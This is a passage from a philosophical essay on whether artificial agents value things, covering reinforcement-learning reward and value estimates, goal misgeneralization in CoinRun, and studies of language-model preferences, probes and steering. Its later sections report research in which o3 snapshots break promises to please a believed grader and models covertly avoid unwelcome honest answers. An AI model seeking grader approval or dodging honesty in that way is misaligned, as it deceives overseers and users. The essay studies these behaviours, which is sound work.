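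Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes such a test. Under his unity condition, we may explain behaviour by thoughts and wants only if doing so unites episodes that otherwise have nothing relevant in common. Suppose an animal waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. The chemical explains all these movements, so we have no grounds for saying that the animal wants food. But if it gets food in many different ways, in response to many different signs, its movements may have nothing in common except that they tend to get it food. Bennett thinks that thermostats fail the condition, and that Dennett should have made it an explicit part of his theory.

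The original eight-row table fails it as well. Everything the program does follows from the rule "go to the shop if possible, otherwise Ann's office, otherwise the kitchen", which does not mention quality. The coffee agent's eight choices follow from the same rule, so they give us no more reason to say it values good coffee.

The result changes if the quality of the coffee can vary. If each of the three sources can be bad, good or very good, there are 27 combinations of grades, and the table needs 216 rows. A fixed ranking of places no longer predicts the agent's choices. Its trips all lead to the best coffee it can get, with cost and distance deciding ties. The idea of good coffee now helps explain the agent's choices, but it explains choices read from the 216-row table just as well.

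One might object that both programs respond only to labels, so they seek coffee labelled "very good" rather than good coffee. Bennett's condition applies here too, because it governs which thoughts and wants we may ascribe as well as whether we may ascribe any. If an agent judged coffee by its smell, by reviews and by its user's expression, and went elsewhere when a label was wrong, we would have a reason to say that it seeks good coffee rather than a label. Bennett accepts that this makes the justification for such ascriptions a matter of degree.

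### Is there a fact about which program values good coffee?

The 216-row table would not trouble Dennett. He describes a second way to make the pictures of bars, in which the program scatters the dots more thickly in some places than others and then repeatedly sharpens the contrast, so the resulting bars have no exact rule behind them. He thinks it could be rational to ignore the difference between the two processes and describe both kinds of picture as bars, even if we had good evidence of which process had made each one. Fodor would insist that the difference matters, because he thought people's beliefs were real only if the pattern was in the underlying process.

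Millhouse (2021) proposes a criterion that is more realist than Dennett's. It measures how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a certain pattern. When a system clearly has the pattern, a short program can do the interpreting. If we apply this to the inner workings of the two coffee programs, the coffee agent is easier to interpret as having a ranking than the table is, because an interpreter can read the agent's ranking directly from the code but would have to work out the table's from hundreds of rows.

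Dennett also thinks that two interpretations of a person could predict her behaviour equally well overall, disagree about particular cases, and both be correct. Each interpreter would treat as noise some behaviour that the other predicted correctly, and no deeper fact would decide between them. For example, one friend might say that Barak values his partnership and treat his neglect of Abby as noise, while another might say that he has stopped valuing it and treat his assurances as noise. On Dennett's view, there may be no further fact about which friend is right, but on the layer account there is, because Barak either has the inner state or doesn't.

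But an inner state is not enough for valuing unless it can have effects. Suppose the programmer adds the line "good coffee is valuable" to the lookup table's code, and no part of the program reads it. Jahn and Beck leave open what makes something a mental representation, so it is unclear whether this line would qualify. Even so, the line would be a poor reason to say that the program values good coffee. A defender of the layer account could exclude it by requiring a state that would produce the characteristic dispositions if nothing interfered.

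Barak would then value his partnership only if he had a state that would restore his concern for Abby once the depression lifted. People who think depression masks his dispositions also expect his concern to return. The two sides would therefore agree about Barak and differ only about whether his ways of caring for Abby all come from one state or are separate habits. The coffee agent and the table differ in the same way.

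Jahn and Beck do not choose between the accounts because they think the choice depends largely on what we want to use the concept of valuing for, and each account may be right for some purposes. The layer account could give deeper explanations of behaviour. The surface account is a better guide to how people will act, and it encourages them to examine themselves rather than rely on what they say they value. Jahn and Beck note the awkward consequence that someone might adopt the surface account because she values self-examination, apply it to herself, and discover that she doesn't value it.

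The layer account is better for finding out whether a valuing grounded an agent's choice. To find that out, we need to ask what the agent would have done if it had valued something else and nothing else about it had changed. McCarthy defines a deliberate action in a similar way, as an output that would have been different if the machine's intentions had been different, and he notes that this makes sense only within a theory that treats the intentions as a separate component. The coffee agent's ordering is such a component, and its designers can change it and watch what happens. The table has no such component, although a ranking describes its choices perfectly. Ryle's view that ascribing a mental state describes a pattern may still be right about what people mean when they say that somebody values something, but a pattern of choices can't explain the choices that make it up.

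## An agent trained by reward

The coffee agent ranks quality first because its designers wrote the ranking, but nobody writes the preferences of an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Such an agent tries actions, receives numbers called rewards, and adjusts itself to get more reward in future. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers, Haas compares this to a newcomer finding her way around London with a map and some trial and error.

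In reinforcement learning, "value" is a technical term for the future reward an agent can expect from a given state. A trained agent may store thousands of such numbers, but that doesn't settle whether it values anything.

### Reward, estimated value and policy

Suppose a robot learns to fetch coffee. Three things in its training are easy to confuse:

- **Reward** is the number the robot receives after an action. Its designers give it 1 for getting good coffee and 0 for everything else.
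- **Estimated value** is the robot's current estimate of the future reward from a state, such as standing at the shop's counter.
- **The policy** is the rule that takes the robot from each state to an action.

In temporal-difference learning, the robot corrects its estimate for a state as soon as it sees what comes next:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + V(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state the robot has just left, s′ is the state it has reached, r is the reward it received on the way, and α is the learning rate. The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the robot got and what it expected. (Many versions also give later rewards less weight.)

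The robot's estimate for the counter starts at 0. It buys a good coffee, receives a reward of 1, and the trip ends. No reward can follow the end state, so its value is 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for the counter changes as follows:

- First trip: 0 + 0.1 × (1 + 0 − 0) = 0.1
- Second trip: 0.1 + 0.1 × (1 + 0 − 0.1) = 0.19

After many trips the estimate approaches 1. The robot also learns about states that bring no reward themselves. On its second trip, it goes from the shop's doorway to the counter, whose estimate is now 0.1, so its estimate for the doorway rises from 0 to 0.01.

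This backward spread is one reason to regard the robot as an agent. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, compares reinforcement learning with supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples of correct outputs. He argues that only reinforcement learning produces agents, because it is sensitive to what an output leads to. The robot goes through the doorway because that leads to the counter, whereas a program that labels photographs of coffee produces its labels regardless of their effects. But an agent in this sense could pursue a goal without valuing it.

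The estimate of 0.19 is a prediction, so it has the direction of fit of a belief. It is too low, and experience corrects it, whereas no evidence could change a goodness score of 10. But experience corrects the estimate only as a forecast of reward. If the coffee turned out to be harmful, the robot could not discover that good coffee should not have earned a reward of 1.

Whether the estimates select the robot's actions depends on its design:

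| Design | What selects the action | What only shapes learning |
|---|---|---|
| The agent predicts where each action leads and picks the state with the highest estimate | Estimated values, with the predictions | Reward |
| The agent has a separate policy (the "actor") and a component that estimates value (the "critic") | The policy | Reward and estimated values |

Reward arrives after the action, so it does not select the action in either design. In an actor-critic agent, the critic's estimates shape the policy during training, but the designers could then delete the critic and the agent would behave exactly as before. So the numbers that researchers call values may not affect which action a trained agent chooses.

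### Desire as what drives learning

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder proposed a reward-based theory of desire in 2004 and developed it with Nomy Arpaly in 2014. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), he holds that desiring something means using representations of it "to drive reward-based learning". He reached this view by looking for what in the brain causes the typical effects of desire, including action and pleasure. He identified the cause as the system that releases dopamine, and argued that its output is a form of unconscious learning.

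Some versions of the coffee robot fit this theory well. If the robot's reward comes from a sensor in the robot that recognises good coffee, the robot uses a representation of good coffee to drive its learning. If a person instead presses a reward button whenever the robot brings good coffee, the representation is in the person's head, and it is less clear that the desire belongs to the robot.

On this theory, even a creature that could neither move nor feel could want sunny days, as long as it represented them and learned from them in the right way. *Three Faces of Desire*, a review of Schroeder's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, also finds an ambiguity in his use of "reward". In psychology, the word means whatever reinforces behaviour, but in ordinary speech it suggests something a person deserves or has worked for. Schroeder argues that learning theory reveals what rewards are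 and that a reward is something one desires, so learning theory should also reveal what desires are. According to the review, this argument works only if the two meanings are the same.

Suppose the designers switch off the robot's learning before putting it to work. It still makes the same trips to the shop. On a strict reading of Schroeder's theory, it has lost all its desires, because its representations of good coffee no longer drive any learning.

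Schroeder could reply that a desire is a lasting form of organisation. A person can want something while asleep, because a representation of it, if one occurred, would contribute to a reward signal. If the designers only stopped the signal from changing the robot, they might have masked its desire, as packing masks a glass's fragility. But this reply would not help if they deleted the code that produces the signal. The two robots would still make identical trips, and it would be odd to say that only one of them wanted coffee.

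He could also say that the robot now acts from habit. He rejects the view that desires are just dispositions to act, partly because habits and intentions also produce action. The appeal to habit is plausible for a robot with only a fixed policy, but less plausible for one that predicts the results of its actions and compares them. If a delivery van blocked the doorway, such a robot could use the back entrance because that also led to the counter. Learning may explain how the robot came to want coffee, but wanting coffee does not seem to consist in learning.

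### Desire as expected reward

Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, identifies desires with expected reward instead. He describes a 1992 experiment by Schultz and colleagues in which monkeys got apple juice if they pressed the left of two levers when a light blinked. At first, their dopamine systems became more active when the juice arrived. Later, they became more active when the light blinked, much as the coffee robot's estimates spread from the counter to the doorway. Pober argues that a desire has to be active before the action it causes, and that only expected reward is active early enough.

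Pober gives the example of Marge, who is disgusted by the thought of frog legs, tries them to be polite, and loves them. On Schroeder's theory, Marge seems to have wanted frog legs all along, or at least something that tastes like them. Pober thinks it is more natural to say she came to want them after the first bite.

His theory also gives a better account of the robot that has stopped learning. If the robot still calculates its estimates and uses them to choose, it still expects reward at the counter. Pober's full definition also refers to learning signals, so he would have to relax it to cover this case.

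Arpaly and Schroeder object that a prediction is true or false and a desire is neither. Pober replies that desires can represent things too. The objection is serious for anyone who distinguishes beliefs from desires by direction of fit, but a designer can partly avoid it by separating the robot's estimate from its tendency to seek the state with the highest estimate. The estimate of 0.19 may be false, but the tendency is neither true nor false. The two together would then function as a desire.

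Even if expected reward is desire, it is unlikely to be valuing. Arpaly and Schroeder believe that an addict's reward system consistently predicts too much reward from the drug. They conclude that this inflated prediction is not one of his intrinsic desires, whereas on Pober's theory it would be part of what he wants. The prediction does not show that he values the drug on either theory, because an unwilling addict could have a very high estimated value, in the technical sense, for a drug he rejects.

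### Estimated value as valence

*On Valence* (Carruthers, 2023) offers a closer connection between these numbers and valuing. Valence is the good or bad aspect of a feeling, such as the pleasantness of drinking when thirsty. Some philosophers think it is a command, "more of this!" or "less of this!". Carruthers thinks it represents how good or bad something is for the organism, much as a rough impression of a crowd represents how many people are there without number words.

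He bases his argument on what valence does. It helps people choose between imagined options, corrects what they have learned about the worth of things, and attracts their attention. It can do this usefully because it carries information about what is good or bad for them. People's tendency to stare at gruesome accidents is also hard to explain on the command theory, since a command to have less of the experience should make them look away.

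The robot's estimates have some of these roles. They are part of how it learns, and in some designs they also guide its choices. In the talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin uses similar considerations to distinguish between artificial systems:

- A simple network in training processes its input before it receives a reward. The reward changes the network afterwards, so it can't be part of how the network evaluates that input.
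- Some networks output a number for each action. Butlin thinks these numbers are more like feelings of motivation, because they are the result of an evaluation and not something the system goes on to use in its thinking.
- AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, has a network that evaluates possible future positions. These evaluations influence its moves during play, when it receives no reward and learns nothing.

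AlphaGo's evaluations are the best candidate of the three, and Butlin sees no reason to think that a system must still be learning in order to have valenced states. For those states to be experiences, the system would also have to be conscious. But Carruthers allows valence to be unconscious, so if liking does not require feeling, an unconscious program might have the kind of liking that Malle calls a valuing.

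Two differences make this doubtful for the coffee robot. The first is that the robot's numbers track a reward its designers chose, whereas Carruthers traces human valence to things that natural selection made rewarding, such as food for the hungry. In reply to a similar worry, Butlin points out that animals have valenced experiences about reproduction, which does not serve their own survival, and that a machine could copy the internal processes involved.

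The second difference is harder to dismiss. Carruthers describes positive and negative valence as two separate scales, processed by largely distinct brain networks. The robot has one scale, and its zero need not mark a boundary between good and bad. If its designers added 5 to every option's estimate, it would make the same choice. Its estimates, like the coffee agent's ordering, rank the options without marking any of them as good or bad.

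### What did the CoinRun agent want?

Even if a trained agent has desires, it can be hard to work out what it desires. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game. A character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

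The researchers then put the coin in other places. The agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), shows that a success rate alone can wrongly suggest an interest in coins. Its agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a program that only moved and jumped to the right, ignoring the coin, got it in 55.50%.

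Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent wanted to reach the right-hand end by examining the critic and the policy separately. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and were not significantly different when a coin was visible. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. If the policy had been steering the agent toward the states with the highest estimates, the agent would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, it ran through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it got there.

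The agent's reward, estimated values and policy therefore suggest three different desires:

| What we take desire to be | Where we look | What the agent wanted |
|---|---|---|
| What drives learning | Reward | The coin |
| Expected reward | The critic's estimates | The wall at the end |
| A disposition to act | The policy | To keep moving right |

The first two answers are open to doubt. The game's code detected that the character had reached the coin, so the agent may never have used a representation of the coin to produce the reward. Pober might regard the wall as only a cue for the coin, as the light was for juice, but then we would expect the coin to affect the estimates too.

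The agent ran past a coin in plain view, which counts against another interpretation, that it wanted the coin but mistakenly expected to find it on the right. A person who mistakenly walked to a café's old address would stop if she passed the café at its new address and recognised it. The agent may have been unable to recognise a coin away from the wall, but then there is little reason to say that it wanted the coin rather than whatever it usually met at the end of a level.

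The agent's choices are best explained by a tendency to move right, not by a goal of reaching the coin or the right-hand end of the level. Moving right is not an outcome the agent could achieve and then stop pursuing. The agent moved skilfully, adapting its jumps to new levels, but nothing in the experiment shows that its policy represented a destination.

The training had also done little to separate these goals, since moving right earned the same reward as seeking the coin. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

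An agent can also come to pursue something that was originally only a means. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When they were plentiful in testing, the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar sign to distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill. Its test levels have at most three reachable chests, so an agent that carries more than three keys is probably prioritizing keys too much.

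Researchers have more recently tried to predict what agents will pursue in new situations. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects, such as a red cross, in mazes. Some agents had one goal and others had two, one after the other. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

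The agents' training did not cover such choices, but their preferences were roughly transitive. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, and the scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and an agent's first goal continued to influence its choices after it had learned a second one. Colour can also matter more than shape. In an earlier maze test by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line.

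Brown and Young call these lasting tendencies values. The tendencies are more general than the CoinRun agent's tendency to run right, because they apply to objects the agents had never seen in training. But each object's score summarizes the agents' choices, and the lookup table's choices also fitted a ranking. On the layer account, we would still need to find a state inside the agent that represents crosses as worth reaching.

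### Does a trained agent pursue reward itself?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues against assuming that all these agents really wanted reward and were only mistaken about how to get it. In his example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the robot led to this, such as a tendency to grab rubbish when it sees some. If the robot was not thinking about the button at the time, the press gives it no particular reason to care about the button.

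An obvious objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the bin is the only red object in the room, training also favours agents that go to red objects. A robot that already cared about tidying might avoid pressing the button, because it could predict that pressing it would make it care about the button instead.

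Turner counts an agent as a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. The CoinRun agent does not meet this standard, since it ran past the only source of reward in the level. But Turner later limited his argument to methods that adjust a policy directly without a model of the environment, which include the method used for CoinRun. Some other algorithms are guaranteed to find the policy with the most reward if they consider every state often enough. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites an argument by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

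Turner also said that he had not analysed what happens when designers start with a language model. Such a model has already learned from text about rewards and training, so it may think about them from the start. Training by reward could then strengthen those thoughts.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) provides evidence that something like this can happen. The researchers studied snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They trained copies of each snapshot on invented documents. In one set, the grader (the automated process that scores the model's outputs) rewarded completing tasks, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership preferred completing tasks. They then gave the copies a task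 that the copies could complete only by breaking a promise.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

This is close to a direct test of what grounds an action, because the researchers changed the model's beliefs and observed whether its choice changed. The later snapshot usually gave up the task when the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, so it wasn't simply determined to finish the task. Across 14 coding tests, later snapshots also tended to side more with the grader. When the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, the model's behaviour changed comparatively little during training.

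The result counts against a general claim that trained agents won't care about reward, but it does not quite meet Turner's standard, because the model followed what it believed the grader approved of and had no option to raise its score directly. Both sets of documents made the earlier snapshot break fewer promises than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. The gap between the two conditions is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

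Højmark and colleagues' test also doesn't show whether the model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself. An employee who works to her manager's targets may care about the targets or only about keeping her job. We could find out by seeing whether she still worked to them once the manager could no longer dismiss her. A similar test might show that a model seeks approval for its own sake, but the model could still be like the addict, who seeks the drug's effects for their own sake without valuing them.

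## A language model asked what it prefers

The coffee robot's designers at least decided what would earn it a reward. A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). Developers first train it to predict a huge amount of human writing, then train it further to respond as a helpful assistant. The model has no labelled store of beliefs, desires or intentions.

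A language model usually answers when asked whether it prefers tea or coffee, but people have written "I prefer coffee" so often that a model could output the sentence without preferring anything. Researchers have therefore tested how consistently models choose between options, whether those choices carry over to other tasks, and whether changing a model's internal states changes its choices.

### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

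In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included getting a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They labelled the outcomes in each pair A and B, asked the model which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only with a letter. They asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders, to estimate how often the model picked one over the other.

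They then fitted a utility function that allows for some inconsistency. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and the probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose tea has an average utility of 1 and coffee has 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.5. The difference between the averages is 0.6 and the square root of the summed variances is 1, so the formula predicts that the model will pick tea 73% of the time. A computer searches for the averages and variances that best match the recorded choices. This procedure doesn't examine the model's internals, so the utilities describe its choices as a ranking describes the lookup table's.

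Mazeika and colleagues found that models with higher scores on a broad multiple-choice exam had more coherent preferences. These models picked the same outcome more consistently across different versions of a question, and they had fewer circular preferences among three outcomes. A model that picked at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models had them in less than 1%. The utilities fitted to the higher-scoring models' choices were also better at predicting choices that the researchers had left out of the fitting.

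The more capable models' choices between gambles also came closer to maximising expected utility. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

These results rule out random answers. They are weaker evidence of completeness, because the model had to answer "A" or "B" and had no option for "no preference". Mary would also have named one friend if somebody had insisted on a single letter.

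### What averaging over both orders can hide

Some models tend to pick whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second. Mazeika and colleagues deal with this by averaging over the two orders. The following invented example shows four models that each choose between tea and coffee 20 times:

| Model | Picks tea when tea comes first | Picks tea when coffee comes first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
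| Picks at random | 5 out of 10 | 5 out of 10 | 50% |
| Always picks the first option | 10 out of 10 | 0 out of 10 | 50% |
| Leans towards tea | 7 out of 10 | 7 out of 10 | 70% |
| Leans towards tea and the first option | 10 out of 10 | 4 out of 10 | 70% |

If the researchers fit utilities to the averages, they can't distinguish the random model from the one that always picks the first option. They also can't distinguish the two models that lean towards tea, even though one would usually pick coffee and the other tea if a user mentioned coffee first.

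Mazeika and colleagues argue that the order of the options affects a model's answer when the model is indifferent between them but has to pick one. GPT-4o, for example, chose "A", the option listed first, in both orders when the choice was between $3,000 and a car. It consistently picked the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Across many models, averaging over the two orders also made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices.

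The example shows that GPT-4o's answers depend on the sum of money as well as the letter, but not that GPT-4o is indifferent between the car and $3,000. If it were indifferent, a small improvement should break the tie, and it should pick $3,100 over the car in both orders. If it still answered "A" both times, it might have a preferential gap like Mary's, or a preference too weak to overcome its tendency to answer "A". The three sums in the example are too far apart to distinguish these possibilities. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) has better materials for this test, because it turns outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list into ladders of seven graded steps.

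*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard for indifference. A model that is indifferent and has no bias towards the first option should give each letter a probability of one half, which researchers can check directly in its output probabilities. A model that always answers "A" fails this check in both orders, even though averaging over the two orders gives each option exactly 50%.

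### Answers that change with the format

Order is one of several features of a question that should not affect the answer. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer scale, or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of the differences between countries in the same surveys.

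They also rewrote job applicants' cover letters in pairs that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and had the models judge them. The models' preferences changed with the number of points on the rating scale and with whether the prompt described the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Asking for reasons before the rating changed the preferences most. That shift is less damaging than the others, because people may also change their minds, sometimes rightly, when they have to think of reasons.

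Mazeika and colleagues had found that GPT-4o's utilities barely changed when they translated the questions into other languages, altered the punctuation or relabelled the options. The two findings can be reconciled. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders of the options and compared whole rankings, which included outcomes as different as saving a child from a terminal illness and receiving a parrot. Khan and colleagues' paired letters differ mainly in tone. A model could rank very different outcomes reliably and still choose according to the format when two options are close.

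The sharpest disagreement is about the value of human lives. Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves to GPT-4o's choices involving different numbers of lives and calculated that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Khan and colleagues compared 11 countries in pairs, with and without offering a neutral answer. GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others when it had no neutral answer, but chose "No preference" for every pair when that option was available.

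Khan and colleagues conclude that the inequality was largely a product of the question. Another possibility is that the model gives the approved answer when it can and reveals a bias when it can't, as a manager might say she has no favourites but always promote the same kind of person. A neutral option alone can't settle this. If the model were only breaking ties, its favouritism should vanish once the other country's option offered more lives. The calculated exchange rate suggests that the favouritism persists, but Khan and colleagues averaged ratings rather than fitting curves, so their experiment doesn't test the rate directly.

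Models also give inconsistent answers across formats when they estimate someone else's preferences. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), six models read a person's description of her preferences and estimated what various flights, apartments and hotels were worth to her. The models' estimates disagreed persistently, especially between types of question. An assistant like SAM that relied on such estimates could therefore buy the bus ticket or not, depending on how its designers worded an internal query about the same user.

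### Choosing a task and then doing it

When a model picks between a parrot and a new law, the choice has no consequences for it, since neither outcome will follow. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made each of 20 models carry out the tasks it chose. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In one experiment, each model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job. Some jobs were tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. The models usually picked the shorter version more often for tedious jobs than for creative jobs that required the same amount of text, which a tendency to keep output short would not explain on its own. This difference tended to be larger in more capable models.

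In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer, and they strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The effect was 310 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, which means that the models would choose an otherwise similar question over one of these about 86% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy and say that an honest and helpful model would have no such aversion. But a person can value honesty and still prefer not to be the one who tells a stranger that his novel is bad. Choosing a different question is not lying, so it conflicts with honesty only if the model values telling unwelcome truths as well as avoiding falsehoods.

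The models also liked what Wang and colleagues call leisure. The researchers first let them write about anything. Another model classed 84% of the 400 essays as contemplative, with memory and attention the most common themes. The researchers then used a language model to write questions that would prompt similar essays, and most of the 20 models preferred these to every kind of question that people had asked on Quora. The match between what the models chose to write about and which questions they preferred is some reason to think that a common tendency lies behind both. However, the models also preferred well-written questions, and a language model had written all the leisure ones, so part of the preference may be for polished prose.

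Wang and colleagues compare their method to experiments in economics, where people have a reason to choose truthfully because they will get what they choose. The comparison assumes that it matters to the model which task it gets. Without that assumption, the experiment observes the model's behavior but doesn't give it a reason to choose truthfully. It still shows more than a survey does, because the choice leads to an action.

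Wang and colleagues also repeated the test for cycles. For the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. But when Wang and colleagues excluded the models with a strong bias towards one position, the trend weakened, and by one of their two measures it was no longer statistically significant. For a set of professional tasks, it was not significant by either measure. They prefer the results that include all the models, because they consider a cycle incoherent whatever its source.

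The source of the cycles matters for whether the model values anything, though it may not matter to someone who wants to exploit the model. The academic with circular preferences among three contracts had a preference about every pair. A model that always picks the first option also produces cycles if the order varies at random, but they can't come from circular preferences, because it has no preference about any of the contracts. Some of the improvement with capability may therefore come from weaker position bias rather than greater consistency in what models value.

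Wang and colleagues argue that training does not easily explain many of these preferences, since developers reward models for tedious work and have no obvious reason to make them dislike real estate, which came last among the industries. They acknowledge that they could not compare the models with versions from before the assistant training. The people who wrote the training text presumably disliked tedium too, so the models could have picked up that dislike from the text.

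### Working for a preferred outcome

A person who values something will often work to get it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether language models do the same. Seven models chose between outcomes such as saving the lives of people of various nationalities or adopting various policies. Utilities fitted to some of these choices predicted 94.4% of the choices that had been held back.

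Next, they asked each model to write essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations. The prompt presented the task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model did the same task once for an outcome it had ranked high and once for one it had ranked low. A panel of other language models compared the two entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

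| What the researchers varied | How often the panel preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome against a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An appeal for greater effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The figure for highly ranked outcomes is indistinguishable from chance. Zhou and Ackerman can rule out the easiest explanations, since the appeal for effort shows that the models could write better and that the panel could tell the difference. The models' rankings of outcomes explained their choices between letters but not the quality of their writing.

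This doesn't show that the rankings were meaningless. A conscientious translator might work equally hard whether the fee went to her favourite charity or one she cared little about, because she values good translation. The models also might not have treated the imaginary sponsor as real, although they wrote worse when the sponsor promised something harmful, so the promise had some effect. But developers had probably trained models to avoid assisting with those harmful outcomes, and that training could have made them write worse regardless of their rankings.

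Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues had earlier found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Zhou and Ackerman's own result fits with this finding. A preference can evidently ground one kind of output but not another, so we need to ask separately, for each kind of action, whether a model's valuing grounds it.

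Studies that compare models' stated principles with their decisions also suggest that the two can differ. Wang and colleagues cite Shen, Clark and Mitra, who found a substantial gap between the values models state and the actions they choose in light of those values, and Huang and colleagues, who found that models agree closely about values but often act differently. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the principles models endorse in general terms with their decisions in detailed scenarios. Wang and colleagues object that these scenarios were still hypothetical. When a model says it would divert a runaway trolley, it is only giving another, more specific opinion.

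Games with several moves are closer to action, but they create a different problem, because a player may give up money now to gain more later. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by looking only at the last round, when there is nothing left to plan for. It uses preferences fitted to models' answers to predict how they will play. The predictions covered the model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. The most consistent mismatch with actual play concerned the model's own money, and poor planning can't explain it.

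### Altering the state behind a choice

A model's behaviour shows whether a preference extends beyond the question that revealed it, but not what produced the choice. To find that out, researchers have to intervene inside the model. A language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token it processes. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If researchers can find weights for which the total predicts some aspect of the model's behaviour, the activations contain information about that aspect.

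In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They had the models choose between tasks, fitted a utility to each task, and trained the probe to predict that utility from the activations at the end of a prompt containing only that task. They call the probe's weights a preference vector.

On tasks not used in its training, the vector's scores correlated with the fitted utilities at about 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. It also worked on topics that the researchers had left out of its training. A similar probe on a separate program that only encodes the content of text did worse, so the vector seems to reflect more than a task's subject.

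Gilg and colleagues tested whether the vector was evaluative or only descriptive. Representing an ice cream as good is evaluative, while representing it as cold is descriptive. The coffee agent's design had the same distinction, with annotations that described each coffee and an ordering that ranked them. The researchers changed what the model favoured and kept the tasks the same. When they told the model in a prompt that it adored cheese, the scores for tasks about cheese changed in line with its choices. When they gave it an evil character, harmful tasks, which had scored 4.52 below harmless ones, scored 1.15 above them. The scores from the probe on the text-encoding program did not reverse in this way.

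Then they altered the activations directly, a technique called steering. They added the preference vector to Gemma's activations for one task in a pair and subtracted it from those for the other. The probability that Gemma chose a given task ranged from about 1% to about 99%, depending on which task's activations they added it to. Adding a random vector of the same size had no effect.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with representations of emotions. They had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and extracted a vector for each emotion from the activations. They then had it choose between 64 activities. It strongly favoured being trusted with something important to someone, ranked formatting data in the middle, and strongly disfavoured helping to defraud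 elderly people.

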